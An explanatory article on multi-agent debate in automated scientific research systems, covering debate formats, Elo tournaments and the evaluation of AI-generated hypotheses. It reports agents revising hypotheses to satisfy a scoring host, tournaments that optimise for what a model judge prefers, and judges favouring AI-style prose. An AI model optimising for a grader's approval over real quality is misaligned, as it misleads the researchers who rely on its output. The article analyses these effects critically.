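# Multi-agent debate in automated scientific research

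## What is multi-agent debate, and why do research systems use it?

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several AI agents read and respond to one another's arguments before the system produces its final output. Each agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. Researchers first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems, and later as a way to improve answers to maths and general-knowledge questions. Debate now also appears in automated research systems, which are programs that take a research topic and do some or all of the work with little human help.

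In a full run, such a system searches the literature, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, analyses the results and writes them up, much as a human researcher would. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides this work into 23 stages and uses debate both to choose its hypotheses and to decide what the results support. Some systems use debate for only one of these decisions. Google's AI co-scientist, for instance, debates and ranks hypotheses but does not run experiments.

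Mistakes in forming hypotheses or interpreting results can carry through to later work. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), points out that an unsound hypothesis can use up an entire experimental run before anyone notices. A wrong reading of the results goes straight into the paper.

### The trouble with self-review

The design that uses the least compute has one model propose a hypothesis and then grade it. Liu and colleagues argue that such a model will tend to confirm its own ideas because it isn't rewarded for disproving them. They base this on incentives rather than measurements, and measurements of related behaviour only partly support it.

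In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took questions with known answers, planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's reply to the success rate for errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering, so the models mostly failed to fix errors in their own replies that they could fix in the user's message. Tsui traces this to training data with almost no examples of a writer changing course. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Data generated by reasoning models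 is full of such corrections, so the 64.5% average probably overstates the problem for reasoning models.

Tests with planted errors also overstate the benefit of a second reader. Tsui ran another test on mistakes that models had made themselves and not corrected. When he showed a model these mistakes as if they came from an outside source, it caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The rest may have been too hard for the model to detect.

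A simpler remedy than debate is to have the model review its text in a new session, with no memory of having written it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for this, partly based on Tsui's result. It hypothesizes that a fresh session removes the blind spot, but its experiments did not measure this directly.

A related worry is that model judges, language models that score or compare outputs in place of a human, favour their own answers, as several studies have reported. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that much of this apparent favouritism came from uncertainty, because a judge that gets a question wrong is also likely to be unsure which answer to it is right. They repeated four earlier studies with a control. Wherever a judge's own answer was the inferior one, they replaced it with an equally inferior answer from another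 model and compared how likely the judge was to vote for each. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, but some bias remained. On one set of open-ended instructions, Qwen 2.5 judges showed no excess preference for their own answers at 3 billion parameters or fewer, but an excess of 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

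In a debate, a second agent can help when a model overlooks a mistake in its own text that it would recognise in someone else's. If the model cannot recognise the mistake in either case, adding a second agent that runs on the same model changes little.

### Three ways to arrange a debate

Suppose a dataset holds tumour measurements from 60 mice, half of which received drug X. Tumours in the treated mice grew more slowly. But the treated mice happened to start with smaller tumours, and starting size may affect growth. Does drug X slow tumour growth in this dataset?

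In **peer debate**, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, and usually vote at the end. For example, two of three agents might first answer yes, while the third objects that the difference in starting size could explain everything. All three then consider that objection when they revise.

A majority vote takes the most frequent of several independently produced answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines it as debate with zero rounds, since it stops before the first exchange. In the mouse example, a majority vote returns yes by two to one. Peer debate could end in a unanimous yes or no, because the objector may give way to the majority, or the two agents who said yes may accept the point about starting size.

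A **role panel** gives the agents different critical jobs. One agent makes the best case that the drug worked, another attacks the statistics, and another checks whether an outsider could repeat the analysis. A further agent, the synthesiser, combines what they say into one output. It might write that treated tumours grew more slowly, that the data do not yet show the drug was the cause, and that the system should rerun the analysis accounting for starting tumour size. The agents don't vote, so an objection raised by only one of them can still reach the output if the synthesiser keeps it. Liu and colleagues use panels of three agents and a synthesiser at both points where their system holds a debate.

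One reason to include an agent whose job is to doubt is that language models rarely propose null hypotheses, such as "drug X makes no difference". In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses from the background of recent scientific papers. Every model proposed null hypotheses less often than the papers' human authors, who rarely did so themselves. The study did not test whether adding a sceptical agent fixes this, but such an agent should help.

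In **judged debate**, two sides defend opposing answers and a human or model judge decides between them. The "yes" side cites the slower growth, and the "no" side replies with the starting sizes. "Yes" answers that the difference persists among the 20 mice whose tumours started out the same size, and "no" replies that only four of those 20 received the drug. The format is attractive because it narrows the dispute to a point that the judge can settle by counting rows, even if the judge can't analyse the whole dataset.

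All of these arrangements have several parts, so researchers cannot tell from a good overall score which part produced it. They find out with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part to measure what it contributes. For example, removing the rounds of exchange from a peer debate leaves a majority vote among the same agents.

### Where the idea came from

Judged debate is the oldest of the three. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too difficult for a human to judge directly. They proposed a game:

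1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of argument to a claim that the judge can assess, without listing everything relevant to the choice. If both argue as well as possible, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

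The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and later theory has worked out conditions under which the wrong side wins. In their own experiment, which involved no language, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier acting as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

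This debate is part of training. The agents play against copies of themselves in the hope that honest argument will become the winning strategy, and afterwards a user can take the opening answer without running a debate. Research systems, by contrast, mostly take models that have already been trained, instruct them to argue, and use the output.

That practice descends from two 2023 papers on getting better answers from language models. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the peer debate described above, mostly with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but the margins of error for the vote and debate overlap. Debate also had the advantage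 that each agent wrote more than once. On the factual tasks, debate again did better than a single agent, but Du and colleagues did not report a majority vote.

They did find cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the initial answers cannot do. They also noticed that the agents tended to accept each other's answers fairly readily. Prompts that made the agents slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

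In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) described a failure of self-review called "Degeneration-of-Thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas through further reflection, even when the answer is wrong. They set one agent to defend an answer and another to oppose it, with a model judge that could end the debate after any round or extract an answer when the rounds ran out. One of their test questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle three times its radius. A model reflecting alone stuck to the intuitive answer of three, while the debate reached the correct answer, four. On 200 such counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0%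 without debate, but on a second task, translating ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, human raters put GPT-3.5 with debate ahead of GPT-4. Liang and colleagues also reported that the judge tended to favour whichever debater ran on the same model.

Newer models have long since overtaken the ones used to get these results, and Choi and colleagues have since traced most of the gain from peer debate to the vote. The two aims of debate have lasted. Irving and colleagues wanted a weak judge to be able to supervise strong agents, so they define success as the judge ending up believing the truth. Du, Liang and their colleagues wanted a higher score, whether or not any human could follow the argument.

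Research systems use ready-made models that criticise one another over a few rounds, as in the 2023 work, and add opposed positions and a separate judge, as in judged debate. But the judge is usually another language model of similar strength, and nobody has trained the debaters so that honesty is the winning strategy. Neither line of work tested this combination on research questions, so we can't assume that their results apply to these systems.

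### Judging without an answer key

Du and colleagues could count how often debate was right on arithmetic problems because they knew the answers beforehand. The question about the mice is similar, since the data exist and anyone can rerun the analysis with starting size included. At the hypothesis stage, however, the proposal might be that drug X will slow tumours carrying a certain mutation. If no mouse with that mutation has received the drug, there is no result to score the debate against when it takes place.

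*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) describes scientific ideation as open-ended, with at least two goals, since an idea has to be both new and sound. A majority vote suits this task poorly because the proposal that most agents produce independently is likely to be the least original. That is one reason to prefer role panels or rankings at the ideation stage.

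Researchers have built partial substitutes for the missing answer key. One is to hide a published paper and test whether a system can rediscover its finding, but Ding and colleagues observe that this works only for discoveries that have already been made. When an idea has no such paper, no dataset in hand and no test ready to run, debate is just one model grading another, and it may settle on whatever persuades the grader.

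To test how well such graders match expert judgment, Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses drawn from the scientists' own recent papers. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings and gave three model judges the same instructions. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 for novelty, feasibility, or probability of being true. Training helps. A small model tuned on the scientists' ratings picked the idea that the expert considered more novel in 69% of biology pairs, while reviewers at academic conferences agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. However, the tuned model learned to predict the scientists' opinions, and those scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own.

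Even experts can badly misjudge research ideas before they are tested. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned project idea in natural-language processing, written either by an expert or by a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had scored all the ideas beforehand, and a panel of similar experts scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Before execution, the AI ideas scored 6.00 on a ten-point scale for expected effectiveness and the expert ideas scored 4.83. After execution, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the expert ideas 4.78. With so few projects, that final difference is not statistically significant, though the steeper fall of the AI ideas is, and newer models may produce ideas that hold up better. The early scores were mostly only weakly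 related to the later ones, so a debate that predicted the reviewers' early opinions perfectly would still have been a poor guide to which projects would work.

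## How do agents debate to propose and rank hypotheses?

A language model can write hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can test them, so a research system has to choose which ones to test. Some systems run a tournament, in which a model judge compares hypotheses in pairs and picks the better one from each pair. Others have a small panel of agents work out a proposal together. Google's Co-Scientist runs a tournament and also uses debate earlier to write some of the competing hypotheses.

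### From a research goal to a reviewed hypothesis

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, from a single sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the goal is to find a new hypothesis about how chemical changes to the pores in a cell's nucleus might cause amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

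The system first turns the goal into a set of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis has to fit the goal, be plausible, new and testable, and not enable harmful research. The scientist can add other criteria, and later reviews and debates use the same list.

A Supervisor agent then queues tasks and assigns them to six kinds of specialised agent. In the study, these agents all ran on Gemini 2.0 models, which Google has since replaced, and differed in their instructions and tools. They work in parallel, so the system may be reviewing some hypotheses while still writing others.

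In Co-Scientist, the **Generation agent** writes the hypotheses. One of its methods is a self-play debate, in which one model simulates several experts who discuss the goal over a number of turns, criticise one another's suggestions and end with a refined hypothesis. This debate has no winner because it is used to draft a hypothesis rather than to choose between two. The agent can also search the web and build on what it finds, or list assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true and assemble a hypothesis from them. It can also read the hypotheses already in the system and look for areas they have missed. Many hypotheses therefore enter the tournament without having come from a debate.

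Next, the **Reflection agent** acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without tools and rejects hypotheses that are plainly wrong, already known or unsafe. It then gives the rest a full review with a literature search. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas from published papers, adding the search lowered the novelty score it gave them from 6.14 to 2.38 out of 10.

The agent can also run a "deep verification" review, which breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one separately. For example, one hypothesis might be that drug X slows tumours with a certain mutation by blocking a protein they depend on. This assumes that the drug reaches the tumour, that it blocks the protein, and that the tumour cells cannot grow without the protein. An error in any of these assumptions would invalidate the hypothesis. An error in the proposed dose might not, and the system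 could correct it in a later version.

In two further reviews, the agent considers what would follow if the hypothesis were true. In one, it searches the literature for puzzling results that the hypothesis would explain better than existing theories do, though it often finds none. In the other, it simulates the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, entirely in text, and notes where the process might fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this simulation rests on the assumption that leading models may have learned enough about how the world works to predict scientific phenomena.

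### Inside a match

Reviewed hypotheses go to the **Ranking agent**, which runs the tournament. For example, hypothesis A might be the one about drug X and the mutation, and hypothesis B might be that drug X works only in combination with a second drug. If both already rank highly, the Ranking agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns about which is better, considering novelty, correctness and testability. One side might argue that a laboratory could test A in a few weeks with existing mice. The other might reply that several groups have already looked at the mutation, while nobody has tried the combination. The agent then names a winner. It compares lower-ranked pairs in a single turn to save compute.

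In a match, the Ranking agent simulates both sides of the debate and gives the verdict, rather than judging between separate models that are each trying to win. The debate is more like a structured way for one judge to think before choosing, and it seems to make the choice more consistent. With a simpler prompt that only asked for a comparison, a judge running on Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Gottweis and colleagues found that the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias.

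Comparing every pair of hypotheses would take too much computation, so the Ranking agent has to choose its matches. A **Proximity agent** measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the Ranking agent is more likely to match similar ones. It also prioritizes new and highly ranked hypotheses. A strong new hypothesis can therefore rise quickly, while one that loses its first few matches may get few chances to recover.

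### How verdicts become ratings

To turn a pile of verdicts into a ranked list, Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. Every hypothesis enters at 1200. Before a match between A and B, the two ratings give an expected score for A:

E = 1/(1+10^((R_B−R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the current ratings, and E lies between 0 and 1. Ignoring draws, it is the probability that A wins. After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from that expectation:

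R_A' = R_A + K(S−E)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is the most points a rating can change in one match. A large K lets ratings respond quickly but makes them less stable. The examples below use K = 32 only as an illustration.

When two new hypotheses are both rated 1200, the exponent is zero and each has an expected score of E = 1/(1+1) = 0.5. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1216, and the loser drops to 1184.

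If a hypothesis rated 1400 is matched against one rated 1200, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Raising 10 to that power gives about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The table shows both possible results.

| Result | Hypothesis at 1400 | Hypothesis at 1200 |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite wins | rises 7.7 points to 1407.7 | falls to 1192.3 |
| The favourite loses | falls 24.3 points to 1375.7 | rises to 1224.3 |

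An upset changes the ratings by about three times as many points as the expected result would, because it gives more information about their errors.

The 0.76 means that the Ranking agent is expected to prefer the hypothesis rated 1400 in about three matches out of four, not that the hypothesis has a 76% chance of being true. The winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. Some hypotheses will therefore finish near the top even if all of them are false. For the same reason, ratings from different tournaments can't be compared.

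Elo also places hypotheses on a single scale of strength, which may not fit a judge's preferences. For example, the judge might prefer A to B because A is more original, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C has better support in the literature. If all three start at 1200 and are compared in that order, A ends at 1198.5, B at 1200.7 and C at 1200.8. The system would rank C first, even though the gaps come only from the order of the comparisons.

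Gottweis and colleagues accept that Elo has limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative quality. They tested this by running Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were correct more often on average. The judge's preferences therefore carry some information about correctness when a question has a known answer, but a new hypothesis about ALS can't be checked this way because there is no known answer to compare it with.

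### What carries over to later rounds

Besides ranking hypotheses, Co-Scientist uses the tournament results to produce more of them through two additional agents.

The **Evolution agent** starts from the top-ranked hypotheses. It may search for articles to fill a gap in the reasoning, or it may make an experiment more practical, simplify an idea or combine the best parts of several. It can also deliberately propose something different from the current leaders. Each new hypothesis enters the tournament without replacing the original. If the agent combines hypotheses A and B into a worse one, the combination should lose its matches, and A and B remain.

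The **Meta-review agent** reads the reviews and match debates and summarises recurring patterns. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round, which changes their behaviour without retraining. In an example from Gottweis and colleagues, 90% of the reviews of a possible ALS drug include the concern that it may not cross from the blood into the brain. Once the meta-review includes this concern, every later review should check for it. The Generation agent uses the same feedback more selectively, to avoid writing hypotheses that merely satisfy past reviewers.

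That risk is hard to remove entirely, because the judge's preferences decide which hypotheses the Evolution agent works on, and the debates feed into the summary that shapes later proposals and reviews. If the judge favors elaborate mechanisms, for example, the system could produce more of them each round while the ratings kept rising. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist does not directly optimize Elo, but they also attribute its rise over a run to these feedback loops.

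The Supervisor keeps statistics, including whether new ideas or improved old ones are doing better, and uses them to decide where to allocate compute and when to stop. During the process, scientists can change the goal, write reviews or enter their own hypotheses, which then compete with the machine's. They also make the final selection. In a study of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and the team chose five for laboratory tests.

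### AutoResearchClaw's panel

In AutoResearchClaw, Liu and colleagues use a panel of three agents instead of a tournament. The Innovator proposes risky hypotheses that challenge common assumptions, the Pragmatist checks whether the available hardware and time allow a test, and the Contrarian looks for weaknesses and for other factors that could produce the same result. A synthesiser turns their arguments into two to four hypotheses that are falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against them.

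Most of the system's test topics come from machine learning. If the topic is detecting fraudulent payments, for example, the Innovator might propose that a detector learns better when its training data includes extra copies with deliberate errors. The Pragmatist might point out that the full dataset would take a week to process and suggest using a tenth of it. The Contrarian might object that the extra copies also make the training set larger, which could explain any improvement.

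The synthesiser has to attach testability criteria and a list of baselines to each hypothesis. In this case, the criteria could require the new detector to catch more fraud without raising more false alarms. The baselines are the alternatives that the experiment will compare with the new method. One should be a detector trained on an equally large set of clean data, to answer the Contrarian's objection. The objection can be useful by changing the experiment, even if it doesn't defeat the hypothesis.

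The panel can produce several hypotheses together, whereas a Co-Scientist match has one winner. The system then tests the hypotheses by running code. If an experiment shows that the approach is fundamentally flawed, the system can return to hypothesis generation and record the failure as new evidence, a decision Liu and colleagues call PIVOT. If the results are weak but the direction seems sound, it adjusts the experiment and tries again.

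Failures also carry over between projects. At the end of a run, the system writes down lessons from its repairs, its changes of direction, human feedback and its checks on the results. It gives each lesson a severity score *s* between 0 and 1, and weights it in later runs by

w = s × 2^(−t/30)

where *t* is the lesson's age in days and 30 days is the default half-life. A lesson with a severity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. The system adds the most relevant lessons to its prompts, so a later panel might learn that a certain dataset was too small to give a clear result.

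Co-Scientist's meta-review draws on reviews and debates, most of which the system wrote itself. AutoResearchClaw's lessons can come from failed experiments, so they can correct a mistaken belief that all the debaters share.

### Giving the debaters different things to read

A Contrarian agent and an Innovator agent that use the same model and literature differ mainly in attitude, so several systems try to give the debaters different knowledge.

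In *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose battery research because a design that performs well in a laboratory can be impractical to manufacture. Their system searches OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, and builds a separate collection of up to 500 abstracts for each of two debaters. It reads a 70,000-character excerpt from each collection, picks out recurring keywords, priorities and ways of solving problems, and uses them to write that debater's persona. In the experiments, one persona specialised in materials and the other in manufacturing.

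The two agents debate for three rounds. In each turn, an agent criticises the other's latest proposal and submits a revised proposal of its own, citing papers from its collection. The system checks that the cited papers are in that collection. This should catch invented references, but a real paper may still fail to support the claim, and the agents see only abstracts.

One debate concerned the anode of a sodium-ion battery, which takes in sodium and swells as the battery charges. The materials agent proposed growing metal compounds on a graphene scaffold, which would conduct well and hold together. The manufacturing agent said this would be hard to scale up and suggested spray drying, a process that makes small spheres in bulk. The materials agent objected that tightly packed spheres are no use if the liquid electrolyte can't get inside them. The manufacturing agent replied that spray drying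 can also make porous spheres. A moderator, acting as synthesiser, settled on porous microspheres reinforced with graphene and made by spray drying.

Each agent contributed to that answer. But the system requires the final plan to use evidence from both sides, which encourages compromise even when one side is right.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested InsightAgents on topics in natural-language processing. The system gives its agents something closer to a researcher's view of a field. It starts from one paper and follows recommendations to related ones for three rounds, keeping those that a model judges relevant. The model then divides the papers into three lines of research and writes an "insight" for each, describing how the approaches have developed, what they assume, what they have found and which problems remain. Each expert agent receives one insight,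 together with the findings and abstracts behind it.

The experts begin by choosing a problem. Each suggests one, and a moderator turns the suggestions into three anonymous candidates and shuffles them. Every expert then ranks all three, giving three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. This method is known as a Borda count. In the example below, the candidates are P, Q and R.

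| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the experts had voted only for their favourites, the result would have been a three-way tie. Q wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Removing the names makes it harder for an expert to favour its own suggestion, though the expert may well recognise it. The Borda count favours problems that everyone finds acceptable, so an unusual problem that one expert loves and two dislike will probably lose.

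Three rounds of debate follow. The experts first propose approaches, and the moderator combines the most promising into a draft. A separate critic reviews the draft with only a summary of the latest discussion, so it hasn't seen the arguments that led the others to agree. The experts revise the draft in response. In the last round, they may address remaining objections but can't introduce a new direction. The moderator then writes the final proposal and lists any unresolved concerns as its limitations.

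In a debate about chatbots that remember their users, one expert proposed limiting how much an uncertain memory could influence a reply. Another pointed out that certainty was not enough, because a reliable memory can still be out of date. The first draft included both points but left the limit vague. After the critic's review, a third expert suggested four fixed levels of influence, and the revised draft made the idea testable.

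The experts' reading lists did differ. Each of the 100 topics had three experts, giving 300 pairs in total, and 289 of those pairs had no supporting paper in common. But the final proposal listed evidence from at least two experts in only 67 of the topics.

VirSci simulates a team of scientists, basing its agents on the profiles of real researchers. The team chooses its own topic, whereas the other systems start from the user's question. Ma and colleagues argue that such profiles make agents differ from one another but don't give them expertise on the topic. A real scientist's past papers may have little relevance to the problem the team has chosen.

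### Debate as a seminar

TianJi, a system for atmospheric science, scores its agents as they debate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) model it on an academic seminar. The user decides how many researcher agents take part and can give them different specialities, such as thermodynamics or the motion of air. In the first round, each agent reads the titles and abstracts of relevant papers and proposes a hypothesis, without debate. From the second round on, the agents criticise one another's hypotheses. An agent whose hypothesis has been criticised replies first and decides which criticisms to accept.

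In TianJi, a host agent scores each hypothesis after every round on how scientific, reasonable, novel and effective it is. The researchers see the scores and revise accordingly. Every agent can read the whole discussion, and at the end a chief scientist agent picks the final hypothesis. A separate part of TianJi can test hypotheses with WRF, a widely used weather model.

Zhang and colleagues tried the seminar on the question of why typhoons sometimes change course abruptly, with three researcher agents and six rounds. The scores rose throughout and were close to full marks from the third round on. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong proof of a high-quality consensus, but the agents were revising their hypotheses to satisfy the host that scored them, so the scores would probably have risen even if the explanations had not improved.

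### The choices that separate these designs

The systems differ in four main ways: what distinguishes the debaters, what they read, how long they argue and who makes the decision.

| System | What distinguishes the debaters | What they read | Length of debate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Simulated experts, or two sides of a match | Web searches, reviews and past feedback | One or more turns per match, until the Supervisor ends the run | Ranking agent, then a scientist |
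| AutoResearchClaw | Critical roles | Literature search and lessons from past runs | One panel, repeated if the system abandons an approach | Synthesiser |
| Multi-Persona Debate System | Personas drawn from the literature | A separate collection of abstracts each | Three rounds | Moderator |
| InsightAgents | Lines of research | An insight, findings and abstracts each | Three rounds after choosing a problem | Experts vote on the problem, moderator writes the proposal |
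| TianJi | Scientific specialities | Titles and abstracts, plus the whole discussion | Adjustable, six in the test | Chief scientist agent |

Assigning roles is the easiest way to make agents disagree, since a developer only has to write a few prompts. It also ensures that the debate covers cost or confounding factors. Giving each debater separate evidence takes more work, because the system has to find and process literature for each one, but it lets one agent contribute information that another was not given. In the battery debate, the roles and evidence were aligned, since the agent assigned to defend manufacturability also had literature on manufacturing.

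More rounds give the agents time to fix a proposal after an objection, as the InsightAgents experts did with their vague limit on memory. They also give them more time to drift towards whatever the critic or host rewards. TianJi's scores were already near the maximum halfway through the test, so the host had little room to distinguish later versions by score.

The selection method affects what kind of hypothesis survives. A pairwise judge can pick a bold idea over a safe one if it is inclined to favour bold ideas. A Borda count tends to remove ideas that divide the experts, and a moderator that must use both sides' evidence tends to blend their ideas. AutoResearchClaw's synthesiser can partly avoid these effects by passing on up to four hypotheses, so that the choice between them depends on experimental results rather than the panel's judgement.

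## Does debate lead to better hypotheses?

Several systems that use debate have produced hypotheses that experts rated well or that held up in laboratory tests. Few researchers have run the same system without the debate, so it is much harder to show that the debate was responsible. The quality of the grading also varies. A model judge can score thousands of hypotheses cheaply, while experts can read dozens and a laboratory can test a handful.

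### Scores from model judges

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and found that the top Elo ratings rose over a run. They take this as a sign that the hypotheses improve as the system uses more compute on them.

But Co-Scientist's own Ranking agent picked the winner of every match. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which compares several automated research systems, describes the tournament as optimisation against an internal model judge, with no laboratory tests in the loop. The rise shows that the system got better at writing hypotheses that its judge picks.

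The top rating can also rise just because a run includes more matches. A new hypothesis that keeps winning three out of four matches against opponents rated 1200 will gradually climb to about 1391, even though the hypothesis hasn't changed.

The check on GPQA is more reassuring, because those questions have known answers. Gottweis and colleagues took the system's top-rated answer to each question in the hardest subset, and 78.4% of those answers were right. That figure reflects the whole system, including its reviews and repeated attempts, so it doesn't show how much the debates contributed.

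Ma and colleagues had two models from outside InsightAgents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compare its proposals with those of three other systems on five criteria. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. InsightAgents scored above 68% on every criterion against Chain of Ideas, which arranges papers into a sequence of developing ideas, and ResearchAgent, which repeatedly criticises and revises its own ideas. Its average scores against those two were between 86.8% and 92.8%.

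The comparison with AI Scientist-v2, which can also run experiments and write papers, was closer. The table shows InsightAgents' share of the points in the study's online and offline knowledge settings. The last two columns cover the only criterion on which the judges disagreed about the winner.

| Judge | Average, online | Average, offline | Disputed criterion, online | Disputed criterion, offline |
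|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8% | 73.8% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 63.3% | 34.0% | 38.5% |

Both judges preferred InsightAgents overall, but on the disputed criterion they chose different systems, each by a wide margin. Ma and colleagues found that InsightAgents did worse than AI Scientist-v2 on feasibility. The systems differ in how they search and organise the literature as well as in whether their agents debate, so debate may not be why InsightAgents was preferred overall.

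Model judges also seem to be biased toward AI-style prose. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave both AI-written and human-written proposals an average score of roughly 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The gap was especially large for clarity and structure. Neither judge favoured proposals from its own developer's models, which suggests a shared preference for AI-style prose. The four human reviewers often disagreed, so their average is only a rough guide.

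This bias matters most when a system competes with human authors, but it could also affect comparisons between systems. A debate gives a model several chances to improve the writing in a proposal, and a judge might prefer the better-written version even if the idea is the same.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports somewhat closer agreement with experts on research proposals than the maximum of 0.35 that Bao and colleagues found for hypotheses. Its best model judge, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, reached a correlation of 0.46 with a human panel, though it scored the proposals 0.83 points lower on average. The lower scores would matter little in a tournament, where only the order counts, but the modest correlation would matter more because it means the judge often ranks proposals differently from the experts.

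Measures based on text can replace the judge's opinion, but they have their own problems. To evaluate VirSci, the system that simulates a team of scientists, Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, used this novelty score:

ON = (HD × CI) / CD

Historical dissimilarity (HD) measures how far an idea's text is from the most similar older papers. Contemporary dissimilarity (CD) measures its distance from the most similar recent papers, and contemporary impact (CI) is based on how often those recent papers have been cited. VirSci's teams did better on such measures than AI Scientist, an earlier single-agent system. But the formula that combines them gives a high score to an idea that resembles popular new papers and differs from old ones. A high score is therefore a fair sign that a topic is timely, but little evidence that the hypothesis is true.

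### Comparisons with and without debate

Gottweis and colleagues tested debate more directly by comparing the Ranking agent's debate prompt with a simpler one. They found that the debate prompt nearly removed the bias towards the second hypothesis.

That makes the tournament fairer, but a judge can lose its position bias without becoming more accurate. Suppose a judge picks the better of two hypotheses 90% of the time when the better one comes second and 50% of the time when it comes first. If each order is equally common, the judge is right 70% of the time. A judge that is right 70% of the time in both orders has no position bias but makes just as many mistakes. Its mistakes don't depend on the order of the hypotheses, which helps when a new hypothesis plays only a few matches.

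A simple method can also address position bias without debate. In its model-judged comparisons, *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) presented every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and combined the verdicts. If a debate prompt does more than correct for order, it should also beat this method with the same amount of compute.

Oh and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of debate to their Multi-Persona Debate System from that of the literature and the personas. They turned two published battery designs into problems without revealing the solutions. For each problem, the system could search only papers from at least a year before the design appeared, and Oh and colleagues then compared its proposal with the published design.

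For the sodium-ion anode, the published solution was a powder of tiny spheres with empty spaces inside that give the material room to swell. It was made by spray drying a mixture that included dextrin, a carbohydrate. The agents' compromise of porous, spray-dried spheres came close but did not reproduce the dextrin method. The same model answering in one pass, with no debate or literature search, proposed particles with a loose core inside a carbon shell, and its proposal was less focused on large-scale manufacturing.

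This comparison changes several things at once, including whether the model had papers to read. Restricting the search by date also doesn't restrict the model's training data. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, which may have been trained on the 2017 anode paper. Oh and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out and treat the case as a test of whether the system finds the right general approach.

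A more useful comparison tested five conditions on 30 matched battery problems, with the condition behind each proposal hidden. Adding either personas or debate to a literature-only version improved the results, and the full system with both had the highest average score. This is evidence that debate helps even when the comparison system has access to papers.

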